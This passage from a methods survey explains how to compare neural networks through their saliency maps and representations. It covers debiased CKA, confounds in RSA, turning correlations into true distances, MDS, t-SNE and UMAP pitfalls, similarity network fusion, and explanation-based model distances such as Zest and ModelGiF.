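The bias matters more because it differs between pairs of networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that it grows with the number of values per image. Networks with large, detailed maps therefore appear more alike than networks with small maps, whatever they have learned.

Murphy and colleagues found the same problem when comparing image networks with brain activity. They used scans of three people viewing photographs of objects, and analyzed the responses to one photograph from each of 720 categories. When they shuffled the photographs so that the scans no longer matched the images given to the network, ordinary CKA hardly fell. A corrected version of CKA was about zero for the shuffled data and, in some brain areas, slightly positive for the correctly ordered data. Only the corrected version showed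 the expected pattern, in which early visual areas resemble a network's early layers most.

### Removing the bias

The correction, called debiased CKA, starts from the table of dot products before any centring and sets its diagonal to zero. It then centres the other entries:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Rᵢ/(n − 2) − Rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Rᵢ is the sum of row i and T is the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal. The diagonal of K̃ stays at zero, and each row now adds up to zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity of the two networks' corrected tables. In the noise example, the tables had only their large diagonals in common. Without the diagonals, the remaining entries are unrelated random numbers whose products cancel out, so the result is about zero. Debiased CKA can be negative. It needs at least four images because with three, the centring makes every entry zero.

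RSA avoids the bias in the same way if the analyst leaves out the diagonal. In the noise example, the dissimilarities between different maps are all close to 1, with random deviations of about 0.004. These deviations are unrelated in the two networks, so the off-diagonal entries of the two RDMs have a correlation of about zero. Including the 50 zeros on the diagonal would raise the correlation to 0.999, because both RDMs have zeros there and values close to 1 everywhere else.

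Gröger and colleagues group RSA with "geometric" measures whose baseline, they argue, depends on the number of dimensions, as CKA's does. This can't be true of the average Pearson or Spearman correlation between off-diagonal entries. When one network's images are shuffled at random, each pair of images is equally likely to be matched with any pair in the other network, so the expected correlation is exactly zero for any number of pixels. The argument does apply to versions of RSA that include the diagonal or don't subtract the mean.

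Gröger and colleagues also describe a second bias, which debiasing does not remove. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. With 16 layers in each network there are 256 pairs, and the highest of 256 chance results can be well above zero. An analyst who computes Grad-CAM maps at several layers has the same problem. To correct for this, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the images, searching all the layer pairs and recording the highest score after each shuffle. The observed maximum is treated as evidence of similarity only if it exceeds nearly all of these chance maxima.

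After such a calibration, much of the evidence that large networks converge on the same representation disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but it remained for a measure of shared nearest neighbours. For saliency maps, such a measure would find the k images whose maps are closest to a given image's map in each network, then calculate the fraction that the two networks share. The fraction expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 0.10 for five neighbours among 50 images, regardless of the number of pixels.

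### When the images produce the similarity

Shuffling removes chance agreement but not agreement that comes from the photographs. Two nearly identical photographs will have similar maps in almost any network, and two very different ones will usually have different maps. This alone can make the RDMs of unrelated networks match. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with first-layer activations from ResNets on 20 small photographs. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a copy of it fine-tuned on similar photographs.

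Cui and colleagues then made a table of how similar the photographs were, pixel by pixel, and subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's table. The CKA of the randomised networks fell to 0.43, and that of the trained pair to 0.72. Part of the original 0.99 probably came from the bias described above, because Cui and colleagues used the ordinary version of CKA with only 20 images. Still, after the correction the trained pair scored higher than the randomised pair, as expected.

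In a larger test, they checked whether CKA could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 per cent of the trained pairs, depending on how they randomised the comparison networks. The corrected version identified all of them. In the last four blocks, neither version identified more than 4 per cent. The correction assumes that image similarity has a linear effect. Like the partial correlation with an edge map, it can also remove similarity that the networks have for good reasons.

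Dujmović and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that two networks can have matching RDMs even if they depend on different features, as long as those features vary together across the images. For instance, one may respond to shape and the other to how shiny a surface is. If balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, the RDMs will match.

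They tested this with VGG-16 networks and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network on the original photographs. For others, they added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, at a position that indicated its category. These networks learned to use only this pixel, classifying photographs perfectly when it was present and with close to chance accuracy when it was absent.

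The positions of the pixels determined the RSA score. In one condition, Dujmović and colleagues placed them so that the distances between positions matched the distances between categories in the normal network's RDM. If the normal network represented cats and dogs similarly, for example, the cat pixel and the dog pixel were close together. When the images included the added pixels, the RSA score between this pixel-based network and the normal one was about as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the normal network's RDM or reversed its pattern. This makes it unlikely that the pixel-based networks had also learned normal features but ignored them in their final layer, since those features would have raised the score in every condition.

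Nobody places such pixels in real photographs, so Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment in which they chose the positions without using an RDM. They put the pixels for animate categories near one another and away from those for inanimate ones, and grouped faces and bodies in a similar way. The resulting network matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Real categories have the same hierarchy, and cats are closer to dogs than to ships in shape, colour and texture. Many features could therefore produce matching RDMs, although the experiments do not show that this explains any particular published result.

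These experiments compared activations. Saliency maps would probably have exposed the pixel-based networks at first order, because a network that depends on one pixel should have its highest score there. But RDMs built from maps can have the same problem. Suppose half the images in a probe set have a watermark in the lower left corner and mostly show horses on the right. The other half have a watermark in the upper right corner and show ships on the left. One network depends on the horses and ships, the other on the watermarks. Each network's maps are similar within each half and different between the halves, so the RSA score is high, although the two networks' maps of any one photograph hardly overlap.

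### Replies to the objection

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two networks with matching RDMs represent the images in the same way by definition, whichever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues answer that even then the result depends on the choice of images, since the pixel-based network matched the normal one only on photographs with added pixels. They also note that many researchers use RSA to learn which features a system depends on, a question this view leaves unanswered.

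Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend RSA by arguing that a later stage of processing can often use the same information however it is distributed over neurons. Dujmović and colleagues accept this but distinguish ignoring which neurons carry the information from ignoring which stimulus features the information is about. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's argument is weak for saliency maps, because each pixel has a fixed position in the image.

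*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) offers some evidence in RSA's favour. The networks were trained to recognise one feature, such as shape, in images where another, such as texture, was correlated with it. RSA was most sensitive to the feature the networks had learned to recognise, even when the correlation was fairly strong. This suggests that an ordinary correlation between features need not mislead RSA, but it does not rule out the stronger case Dujmović and colleagues constructed, in which the whole pattern of distances matches.

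RSA can also make networks with the same function look different. *What shapes feature representations?* describes two solutions to the exclusive-or problem (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) whose RDMs are negatively correlated. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that some features account for far more of the variance in a network's activations than others. These features can dominate the RDM even if the network computes other features just as well.

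*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works out when RSA can be trusted in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps. Such a network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. For some kinds of solution, the activations can change freely without changing the function, so RSA scores fluctuate unpredictably. RSA reliably tracked function only when extra constraints allowed just one similarity table for each function. Even then, two networks with the same function but different constraints did not match perfectly.

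Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on more varied sets of images and changing suspected features in controlled experiments, rather than rejecting RSA. They repeat this advice in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024). In the watermark example, an analyst could erase the watermarks or move each one to a random corner of its photograph. The first network's maps would hardly change, but the second's would move or disappear, so the RSA score would fall.

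### RDMs of maps and RDMs of activations

Most published second-order comparisons, including the one by Re Depaolini and Hasson, use activations. An RDM of saliency maps instead mainly reflects where the objects are, unless they all have roughly the same position. Suppose three photographs show a dog on the left, a dog on the right and a car on the left. A late layer of a good classifier will have similar activations for the two dogs, but the classifier's saliency maps will be most similar for the dog and the car on the left, because their high scores are in the same place. When object positions vary like this, any two networks that find the objects will have a high RSA score.

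An analyst can reduce this problem by cropping the photographs around the object, or by building a third RDM from outlines of the objects and holding it constant with a partial correlation. The formula is the same as for edge maps, with RDM entries in place of pixels.

Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, built an RDM that could serve as another control. For each of 1,150 photographs, they mapped how much each point stands out from its surroundings in colour, brightness and orientation, without using a network. They then compared the RDM of these maps with RDMs of activations from several networks. ResNets matched it more closely than vision transformers did. In the earliest layers of ResNets trained with CLIP's method, which matches images with their captions, the relation was negative. Opiełka and colleagues interpret the negative relation as suppression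 of conspicuous details. If two networks' attribution RDMs match only because both networks follow conspicuous details, holding the RDM of the photographs' maps constant should remove much of the similarity.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* used CKA to compare 12 explanation methods that score how much each training document contributed to a language model's output. Each method represents a document as a list of numbers, such as the gradient the document produces in training, and CKA compares the methods' tables of similarities between documents. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, had strongly similar tables, but their final scores agreed only moderately. Methods that use different kinds of information agreed little in either their tables or their scores. The paper gives the formula for ordinary CKA, so unless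 the calculations included a correction, the long lists of numbers from gradients could have raised some of the CKA values.

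## Placing networks in a space by their dissimilarities

RSA and CKA each give one score for the whole probe set, but pixel correlation gives a separate score for every image. The analyst has to combine the per-image correlations into one distance for each pair of networks before placing the networks as points.

### Combining the images

To compare two networks over many images, one can average the similarities between their maps, or join each network's maps into one long list of numbers and compare the two lists once. Published systems have used both methods, and the results can be very different. Suppose two networks each produce one map for each of two images. For the first image, both maps have a norm of 10 and their cosine similarity is 1. For the second, both have a norm of 1 and their cosine similarity is 0. The average cosine is 0.5. For the joined lists, the dot product is 100 and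 each list has a squared norm of 101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99.

Joining the maps gives each image a weight equal to the product of its two maps' lengths. This is reasonable for integrated gradients, where a larger score means a larger change in the output, but less so for gradients of probabilities, which shrink as a network becomes certain. If two networks have logit gradients of constant size, an image that both label with a probability of 0.6 counts nearly 600 times as much as one that both label with 0.99.

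Correlating joined lists causes another problem, because the formula subtracts one overall mean instead of each map's own mean. Suppose both networks' maps have a mean of 0 for one image and 10 for the other. Within each map the values have a variance of 1, and for each image the two networks' maps are uncorrelated. Both per-image correlations are then zero, but the joined lists have a correlation of 25/26, or about 0.96. Standardising every map before joining them, by subtracting its mean and then dividing by its norm, solves both problems. The correlation of the joined lists then equals the average of the per-image correlations.

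An average correlation can hide a lot of variation across images. Two networks whose maps correlate at 0.9 on half the images and 0.1 on the rest have the same average as two whose maps correlate at 0.5 on every image. The spread across images should therefore accompany the average.

Multiplying similarities across many images can hide differences in how far apart networks are. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks' output probabilities, using an overlap for each image that is 1 when two predictions are identical. Treating all the predictions as one joint distribution means multiplying these overlaps. With 100 images, the product is close to zero whether the overlap on every image is 0.9 or 0.8, so a distance based directly on the product is near its maximum in both cases. Mao and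 colleagues instead averaged the negative logarithms of the overlaps, which gives distances of 0.11 and 0.22.

### Which dissimilarities behave like distances

A metric is a dissimilarity that is the same in both directions, is zero only for identical objects, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third object is never shorter than going directly. One minus the correlation is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality.

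Suppose the maps of A and B are uncorrelated and equally variable, and C's map is their sum. C then correlates at 0.71 with each, so its dissimilarity to each is 0.29. These two dissimilarities add up to less than 0.6, but the dissimilarity between A and B is 1, which violates the triangle inequality. Solo (2019) explains in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* that this matters for grouping, because A and B may be far apart even when both are close to C, which would seem to put all three in one group.

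Violations also occur in real comparisons. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* compared the activity of 48 brain regions in mice using RSA with Spearman correlation, and 14 of the 1,128 pairs violated the inequality. About 10 per cent of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of artificial networks also violated it when the dissimilarity was one minus another correlation measure. Replacing this measure with a true metric also changed the tree that grouped the brain regions.

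The remedy is to take a square root. If a and b are standardised maps, each with a mean of zero and a length of 1, their squared Euclidean distance is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − r)

Therefore √(2(1 − r)) is an ordinary straight-line distance. In the example, the distance from A to B is 1.41 directly and 1.53 through C. Taking the square root doesn't change which pairs are closest. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) lists alternatives, including the angle whose cosine is r. If the signs of the maps are arbitrary and a map and its negative count as the same, √(1 − r²) satisfies the triangle inequality but 1 − |r| does not.

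Averaging r over the images preserves this property. If r̄ is the average correlation, √(2(1 − r̄)) is the distance between the two networks' joined standardised maps, divided by the square root of the number of images. Averaging the per-image distances √(2(1 − r)) instead also gives a metric, but a set of points with exactly those straight-line distances may not exist.

The guarantee holds only if every pair of networks is compared on the same images. If an analyst leaves out images that either network in a pair gets wrong, the three pairs among networks A, B and C may each be compared on a different set. A and B could then each match C perfectly but be uncorrelated with each other. Leaving out blank maps pair by pair, correcting each correlation for noise, or subtracting a separate baseline from each correlation can also break the guarantee.

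### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of distances into coordinates. If a higher correlation means a smaller distance, and the average correlation is 0.8 between networks A and B but 0.2 between C and each of them, MDS places A and B close together and C farther away.

1. Square the distances. Since d² = 2(1 − r), the squared distances are 0.4 for A and B, 1.6 for A and C, and 1.6 for B and C.
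2. Double-centre the table. For each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. The row means are 0.67, 0.67 and 1.07, and the overall mean is 0.8. The entry for A and B becomes −½ × (0.4 − 0.67 − 0.67 + 0.8) = 0.07.
3. Decompose the result into perpendicular axes. Each axis has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the networks' squared coordinates on it. Here the eigenvalues are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.
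4. Keep the axes with the largest eigenvalues, usually two for a chart.

The complete centred table and the coordinates are as follows.

| Network | A | B | C | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.27 | −0.33 | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| C | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.82 | 0 |

A and B are √0.4 ≈ 0.63 apart on the chart, and C is √1.6 ≈ 1.26 from both. The first axis alone would put A and B at the same point. The directions of the axes have no meaning of their own, because rotating or mirroring the chart leaves every distance unchanged.

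Mao and colleagues give a formula for adding a new network to an existing chart without moving the others. If a network D correlates at 0.5 with A, B and C, its true distance from each is 1. The formula places D at (−0.16, 0), only 0.65 from each. The rest of the distance lies along a third dimension, which the chart leaves out. Networks in the middle of an MDS chart may therefore be less similar to their neighbours than they appear.

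### Negative eigenvalues and stress

Some tables of dissimilarities don't correspond to any set of points in ordinary space. Classical MDS then produces negative eigenvalues, which happens often, according to *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding* (2019). The earlier example with correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and 0 is such a case with 1 − r as the distance. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.11. On the first axis, A and B are at opposite ends and C is halfway, 0.5 from each. Squared differences along the second axis are subtracted because its eigenvalue is negative. The squared distance between A and C is therefore 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, which matches the required distance of 0.29 up to rounding. This subtraction allows the triangle inequality to fail, as *Visualizing theory space* (2017) points out.

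Dropping the negative axis would leave A and C 0.5 apart on the chart instead of 0.29. Mao and colleagues keep such axes, although viewers then have to remember that separation along them reduces the distance. If distances are computed as √(2(1 − r̄)) on the same images for every pair, negative eigenvalues should arise only from rounding errors. A large one means the table contains inconsistent distances.

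An analyst also needs to know how much a chart leaves out. Mao and colleagues calculate the preserved share as

1 − √(Σ λ² over dropped axes / Σ λ² over all axes)

where λ is an eigenvalue. Keeping only the first axis in the example with A, B and C preserves 0.80. Mao and colleagues charted about 150,000 networks, saved at different moments during the training of 2,296 configurations. Three axes preserved 76 per cent and 50 axes preserved 98 per cent. But these networks included many stages of the same training runs, which all progressed towards the same correct labels. A collection of fully trained networks, compared by their saliency maps, may need many more axes.

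Other versions of MDS start with a rough arrangement and move the points to reduce the stress, a measure of the mismatch between the chart and the table:

stress = √(Σ (chart distance − true distance)² / Σ (chart distance)²)

Four networks with unrelated maps are all equally far apart. The best two-dimensional arrangement is a square, which has a stress of 0.17 and makes the two diagonal pairs appear 41 per cent farther apart than the others. The choice of which networks to place diagonally opposite each other is arbitrary. This distortion gets worse with more networks and is likely to affect noisy saliency maps, whose correlations are often all close to zero.

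*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* found that placing networks in two dimensions greatly distorted the distances between them, while about 20 dimensions were adequate. With enough dimensions, 95 per cent of the distances were within about 5 per cent of their true values for the brain regions and within 10 per cent for 2,000 artificial networks. Calculations such as predicting a network's accuracy from its position should therefore use the higher-dimensional coordinates or the original distances, not a two-dimensional plot.

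Non-metric MDS fits only the order of the dissimilarities, so it makes no difference whether they are computed as 1 − r or its square root. It alternates between finding the best order-preserving transformation of the dissimilarities and moving the points to match it. Using only the order is useful if the scale of the measure is arbitrary, but it constrains the positions of a small set of networks very little. Any triangle in which AB is the shortest side and C is equally far from A and B would fit the example perfectly, so a stress of zero with few networks is weak evidence that the chart is accurate.

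### Trees, t-SNE and UMAP

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree, or dendrogram. It starts with every network as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. With average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average dissimilarity over all pairs with one network in each. In the example, A and B merge at a height of 0.63, and C joins them at 1.26. Only the heights show dissimilarity. The branches at any merger can swap sides, so two networks next to each other at the bottom of the tree may be very dissimilar.

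The cophenetic correlation measures how well a tree fits the data. It is the correlation, over all pairs of networks, between their original distance and the height at which they first join in the tree. The clustering algorithm always produces a tree, even for unrelated networks, so a tree alone is not evidence that the networks form groups.

t-SNE, a popular method for drawing large datasets, tries to keep neighbours together. It converts the distances from network i into probabilities:

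pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The method adjusts the width σᵢ for each network so that all networks have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then calculates similar probabilities from the distances between points on a chart, and arranges the points so that these probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. The perplexity can't exceed the number of other networks, so the usual values of 30 or 50 are impossible when comparing 20 networks.

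*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE chart can't reveal how distinct groups are. Adding a constant to all the squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change them either, because the widths adjust. Suppose one set of networks correlates at 0.9 within two groups and 0.1 between them, while another set correlates at 0.12 within groups and 0.10 between them. Since d² = 2(1 − r), the squared distances in the two sets differ only by scaling and an added constant, so their t-SNE charts are identical.

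Bergam and colleagues also took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed their squared distances by no more than about 1 per cent. With carefully chosen changes, they could produce very different t-SNE charts. Random errors would not be so carefully chosen, but noisy saliency maps with low correlations are also nearly equally far apart, so t-SNE is a poor choice for them.

The same restrictions apply to UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points to preserve these links. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters anyway. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method. They consider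 t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, density or how well classes are separated.

Their inclusion of outliers is hard to reconcile with the results of Bergam and colleagues, who prove that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from all the others and found in experiments that distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A network that stands apart on the chart may deserve a closer look, but one inside a cluster could still be an outlier.

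| Picture | What a reader may infer | What a reader should not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Classical or metric MDS | Approximate distances between all pairs, if the chart leaves little out | A meaning for the axes, or similarity from closeness alone |
| Non-metric MDS | The approximate order of the distances, if stress is low | That one distance is twice another |
| Dendrogram | Approximate dissimilarity, from the height at which two networks join | Similarity from the order along the bottom |
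| t-SNE or UMAP | Likely neighbours and possible groups | Distances between groups, their density, or how far away an outlier is |

A heatmap of the full distance table for a few dozen networks is small enough to print beside any of these pictures, and it would immediately show the difference between within-group correlations of 0.9 and 0.12.

### Drawing the uncertainty

Each network's position depends partly on the choice of images, which a chart with one dot per network doesn't show. To estimate how much, the analyst can resample the probe set, as for the confidence interval of an average correlation, and embed the networks again each time. Because the orientation of each new chart is arbitrary, the analyst has to rotate it, and mirror it if necessary, to match the original as closely as possible. After several hundred repetitions, each network has a cloud of points, and the analyst can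 draw an outline around the central 95 per cent.

If the same photograph appears twice in a resampled probe set, the pair adds a zero to every RDM and raises the RSA scores, just as including the diagonal would. The analyst should leave out such pairs.

To show differences between training runs, the chart needs several trained copies of each network, each plotted as its own point. In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) retrained every architecture four times when they charted networks for handwritten digits by their activations. The chart depended strongly on an adjustable setting in their measure. With one value, wide and shallow networks formed an outer ring, while with a larger value the networks were grouped by depth. An analyst should therefore also redraw the chart with other reasonable settings.

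Even a chart with several copies of each architecture can make the architectures look too distinct. Suppose there are ten copies each of two architectures, with gradient maps that correlate at 0.26 within an architecture and 0.16 between them. The average distances are 1.22 and 1.30, so copies of the same architecture are almost as far apart as copies of different ones. Yet if these correlations hold exactly for every pair, the first axis of classical MDS puts all the copies of one architecture at 0.29 and all the copies of the other at −0.29. This axis accounts for only 12 per cent of the eigenvalue total. The differences between copies of the same architecture are spread over 18 other axes, and a two-dimensional chart can show only one of them. The average distances within and between architectures should therefore appear next to the chart.

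A permutation test can check whether two architectures differ from each other more than copies of the same architecture do. The analyst subtracts the average distance within architectures from the average distance between them, then repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the copies into two equal groups. Three copies of each architecture allow only ten divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. Four copies allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.03.

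### Fusing several measures

Different measures of similarity can produce different charts of the same networks. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) combines seven measures to compare 35 image networks. These include convolutional networks and transformers, some trained with labels (supervised) and others without (self-supervised). The measures compare activations, not saliency maps, but the method needs only a table of similarities from each measure, so it could also be applied to saliency maps.

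The method, similarity network fusion, comes from biology, where researchers use it to combine several kinds of data. Wu and colleagues converted each measure's table into a network of links, with stronger links between more similar models. They adjusted the scale of each link to the distances between the two models and their five nearest neighbours. For each measure, they also made a sparse version S that kept only the links to these neighbours. They then updated every measure's table P repeatedly:

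new P = S × (average of the other measures' P) × Sᵀ

followed by a small adjustment for numerical stability. Each update spreads the similarities found by the other measures along the links between a model's nearest neighbours. Links that several measures support become stronger, while weak links found by only one measure tend to fade. The average of the final tables is the fused similarity.

Wu and colleagues tested the fused table by measuring how well it separated families of models with the same kind of architecture and training. Their score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by a pooled standard deviation. It was 3.95 for RSA, the best single measure, and 12.42 for the fused table. Averaging the seven tables did not give the same improvement.

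Spreading similarity among neighbours makes groups more uniform, which reduces the standard deviation and raises d′ even without new information. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the fused table contains three times as much information about the families. A useful control would apply the same spreading to several noisy versions of a single measure. The test also scores a measure by its agreement with known families, so a measure that correctly showed two families to be alike would score worse.

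Wu and colleagues then applied hierarchical clustering to the fused table. Supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers formed separate groups, while most self-supervised models formed one group regardless of architecture. The exceptions were models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, which grouped with two hybrid architectures. The resulting tree had a higher cophenetic correlation than trees built from single measures. When the probe set was the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the supervised groups stayed the same but the self-supervised ones changed, so the grouping depended partly on the images.

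An analyst could fuse Pearson correlation, top-k overlap and RSA scores of saliency maps in the same way. But if edges in the photographs raise all three scores, fusion will strengthen the resulting links as if the scores were independent evidence. The analyst should check each measure against its own baseline before fusing them. Wu and colleagues also recommend keeping the individual measures, because the fused table doesn't show which kind of similarity put two models in the same group.

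## Model distances built from explanations, and how well they work

The best test of a model distance is whether it predicts something that takes far more computation to measure directly. One example is transfer, the reuse of a trained network's features for a new task. Taskonomy measured transfer between vision tasks such as estimating depth, finding edges and classifying objects by training a network for each task, then training further networks to test how well the features from one task served another. This took thousands of hours on graphics processors (GPUs). A model distance that ranked the networks in roughly the same order would avoid most of that computation.

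### The reciprocal of the mean cosine

Song and colleagues tried this in 2019 with 20 of the Taskonomy networks and about 1,000 unlabelled images. Their distance between networks A and B is

d(A, B) = N / Σ cos(Aₖ, Bₖ)

where N is the number of images and Aₖ and Bₖ are the two networks' maps of image k, averaged over the units of the encoder's output. This is 1 divided by the mean cosine similarity. The calculation took about 20 GPU hours for all 20 networks.

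Because the distance is the reciprocal of the mean cosine, a network is at distance 1 from itself instead of 0. The distance grows from 2 at a mean cosine of 0.5 to 100 at 0.01, and is undefined at zero. A mean cosine of −0.1 gives a distance of −10, so two networks with slightly opposed maps would seem closer than two identical ones. If all the mean cosines are positive, the formula still ranks the networks correctly, which is enough for choosing the nearest one.

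Song and colleagues also used the distances to draw trees, and the stretching can change those trees. Suppose a group contains two networks whose maps have mean cosines of 0.5 and 0.02 with the maps of network C, and 0.05 each with those of network D. The distances to C are 2 and 50, which average 26, while both distances to D are 20. With average linkage, D is therefore closer to the group, although C's maps are much more similar to the group's on average. With one minus the cosine as the distance, the averages are 0.74 for C and 0.95 for D, so C is closer.

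Song and colleagues tested the ranking by taking each task in turn as the target and counting the five sources with the best measured transfer as correct. With LRP maps and photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, about 85 per cent of the three networks nearest to each target were correct on average. Random choices would be right 26 per cent of the time, since five of the 19 possible sources are correct for each target.

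LRP and gradient times input generally did better than the absolute gradient. Song and colleagues suggest this is because gradients alone do not fully capture how relevant a pixel is to the output. If they averaged the maps with a single backward pass, the resulting error in the absolute gradient may also have contributed to its worse results.

The choice of images mattered less. The tree hardly changed when the number of images varied between 100 and 2,000. COCO and a set of indoor scenes even gave better predictions of transfer than Taskonomy's own images, possibly because their textures are more complex.

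Transfer can work better from A to B than from B to A, but the distance is symmetric and can't record this difference. In Taskonomy's measurements, the network for three-dimensional edges had an average rank of 5.4 as a source for other tasks, and the network for vanishing points had an average rank of 14.2. A symmetric distance can still give each target its own ranking of sources, since each ranking uses only the distances to that target.

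### Agreement with activations

The method assumes that networks with similar maps also have similar activations. Song and colleagues checked this with SVCCA, a measure that averages the correlations between matching combinations of neurons in two networks. They compared the table of SVCCA scores for all pairs of networks with the table from attribution maps. The two tables had a Pearson correlation of 0.939 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.660.

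This gap probably arises because a few entries with very high similarity dominate the Pearson correlation. Some pairs of tasks are nearly the same, such as estimating depth and estimating how thick a mist would look at each point. A curved relation can't explain the gap, because a curve that always rises would leave the Spearman correlation at 1.

The diagonal could have the same effect. Song and colleagues do not say whether they left out the 20 entries that compare each network with itself. Suppose the other 380 entries in the two tables are unrelated, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in each table. Including the 20 diagonal entries, which all equal 1, would still give a Pearson correlation of 0.93, while the Spearman correlation would be about 0.14. The reported Spearman correlation of 0.660 would then correspond to about 0.60 without the diagonal. That is still considerable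 agreement, but the Pearson correlation of 0.939 should not be taken as evidence that maps can replace activations.

All 20 encoders had the same architecture, a modified ResNet50, so Song and colleagues added a second test with 18 networks from the internet that differed in architecture, task and input size. Ten classifiers trained on ImageNet formed one group, with the three ResNets close together. Four networks that fill in missing parts of pictures formed another group, although they were trained on different images.

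Song and colleagues interpret the second group as a sign that networks for the same task are alike whatever data they learned from. However, the four networks also had the same architecture, which could also explain their similarity. In a more convincing check, they added a network from another source that colours black-and-white photographs, and the network closest to it was Taskonomy's own colouring network. They did not measure transfer between the 18 networks, so this part of the study shows only that the groups are plausible and similar to those from SVCCA.

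In 2020, several of the same researchers proposed DEPARA, which also compares how networks relate inputs to one another. It represents each network as a graph. Each node is an image with its attribution map, and each link records how similar the network's features are for two images. Comparing the nodes of two graphs is a first-order comparison, and comparing the links is a second-order comparison of activations. Using both can distinguish two networks that respond to the same part of every image but group the images differently.

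### Zest: comparing linear approximations

Gradients require access to the inside of a network, which the owner of a commercial service may not provide. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Zest of LIME*, proposed a distance that needs only outputs. Their method, Zest, runs LIME for each network on a set of reference images, which gives every segment (superpixel) of an image one weight per class. All of a network's weights, joined into one long list, form its signature. The distance between two networks with signatures s_A and s_B is

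d(A, B) = 1 − cos(s_A, s_B)

Suppose we have two reference images with two segments each, and one class. If A's weights are (0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2), and B's are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), the signatures have a dot product of 0.43 and squared lengths of 0.50 and 0.46. The cosine is 0.90 and the distance is 0.10. A realistic signature, with 128 images, 50 segments per image and ten classes, has 64,000 entries.

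A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so when masking a segment lowers one probability, it raises others by the same total. If the linear models use the same masks and include every segment, each segment's weights therefore add up to zero over the classes. Because Zest's signature includes all the classes, it then has a mean of zero, and the cosine similarity between two signatures equals their Pearson correlation. This avoids the problem that unrelated maps with only positive scores have a high cosine similarity.

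Jia, Chen and colleagues call the method architecture-independent because it can compare networks with different architectures, but architecture can still affect the distances. *Bad Citrus* (2022), by other researchers, measured Zest distances between 13 networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For nearly all the networks it checked, the nearest neighbour came from the same family of architectures. The order of the neighbours was less stable with only 32 reference images.

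The same steps would work for text, with words in place of segments. To compare language models, however, the analyst would have to choose an output that both models share. Two models may divide text into different tokens, so even their next-token probabilities are not always comparable. The probabilities of a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", would be easier to use.

### ModelGiF: accumulating gradients along a path

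Song, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ModelGiF*, object that Zest and the earlier methods describe a network only at a small number of chosen images. Their alternative follows the network's gradient from a blank image x₀ to a reference image x₁. At each point of the path, it records the sum of the gradients so far:

g(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ∇M(x₀ + α(x₁ − x₀)) dα

Here M is the network's output as a single number, and t runs from 0 at the blank image to 1 at the reference image. The distance compares the two networks' accumulated gradients at every point and adds up the results over K reference images:

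d(A, B) = Σₖ ∫₀¹ (1 − cos(g_A,ₖ(t), g_B,ₖ(t))) dt

In practice, a sum over regularly spaced points replaces the integral.

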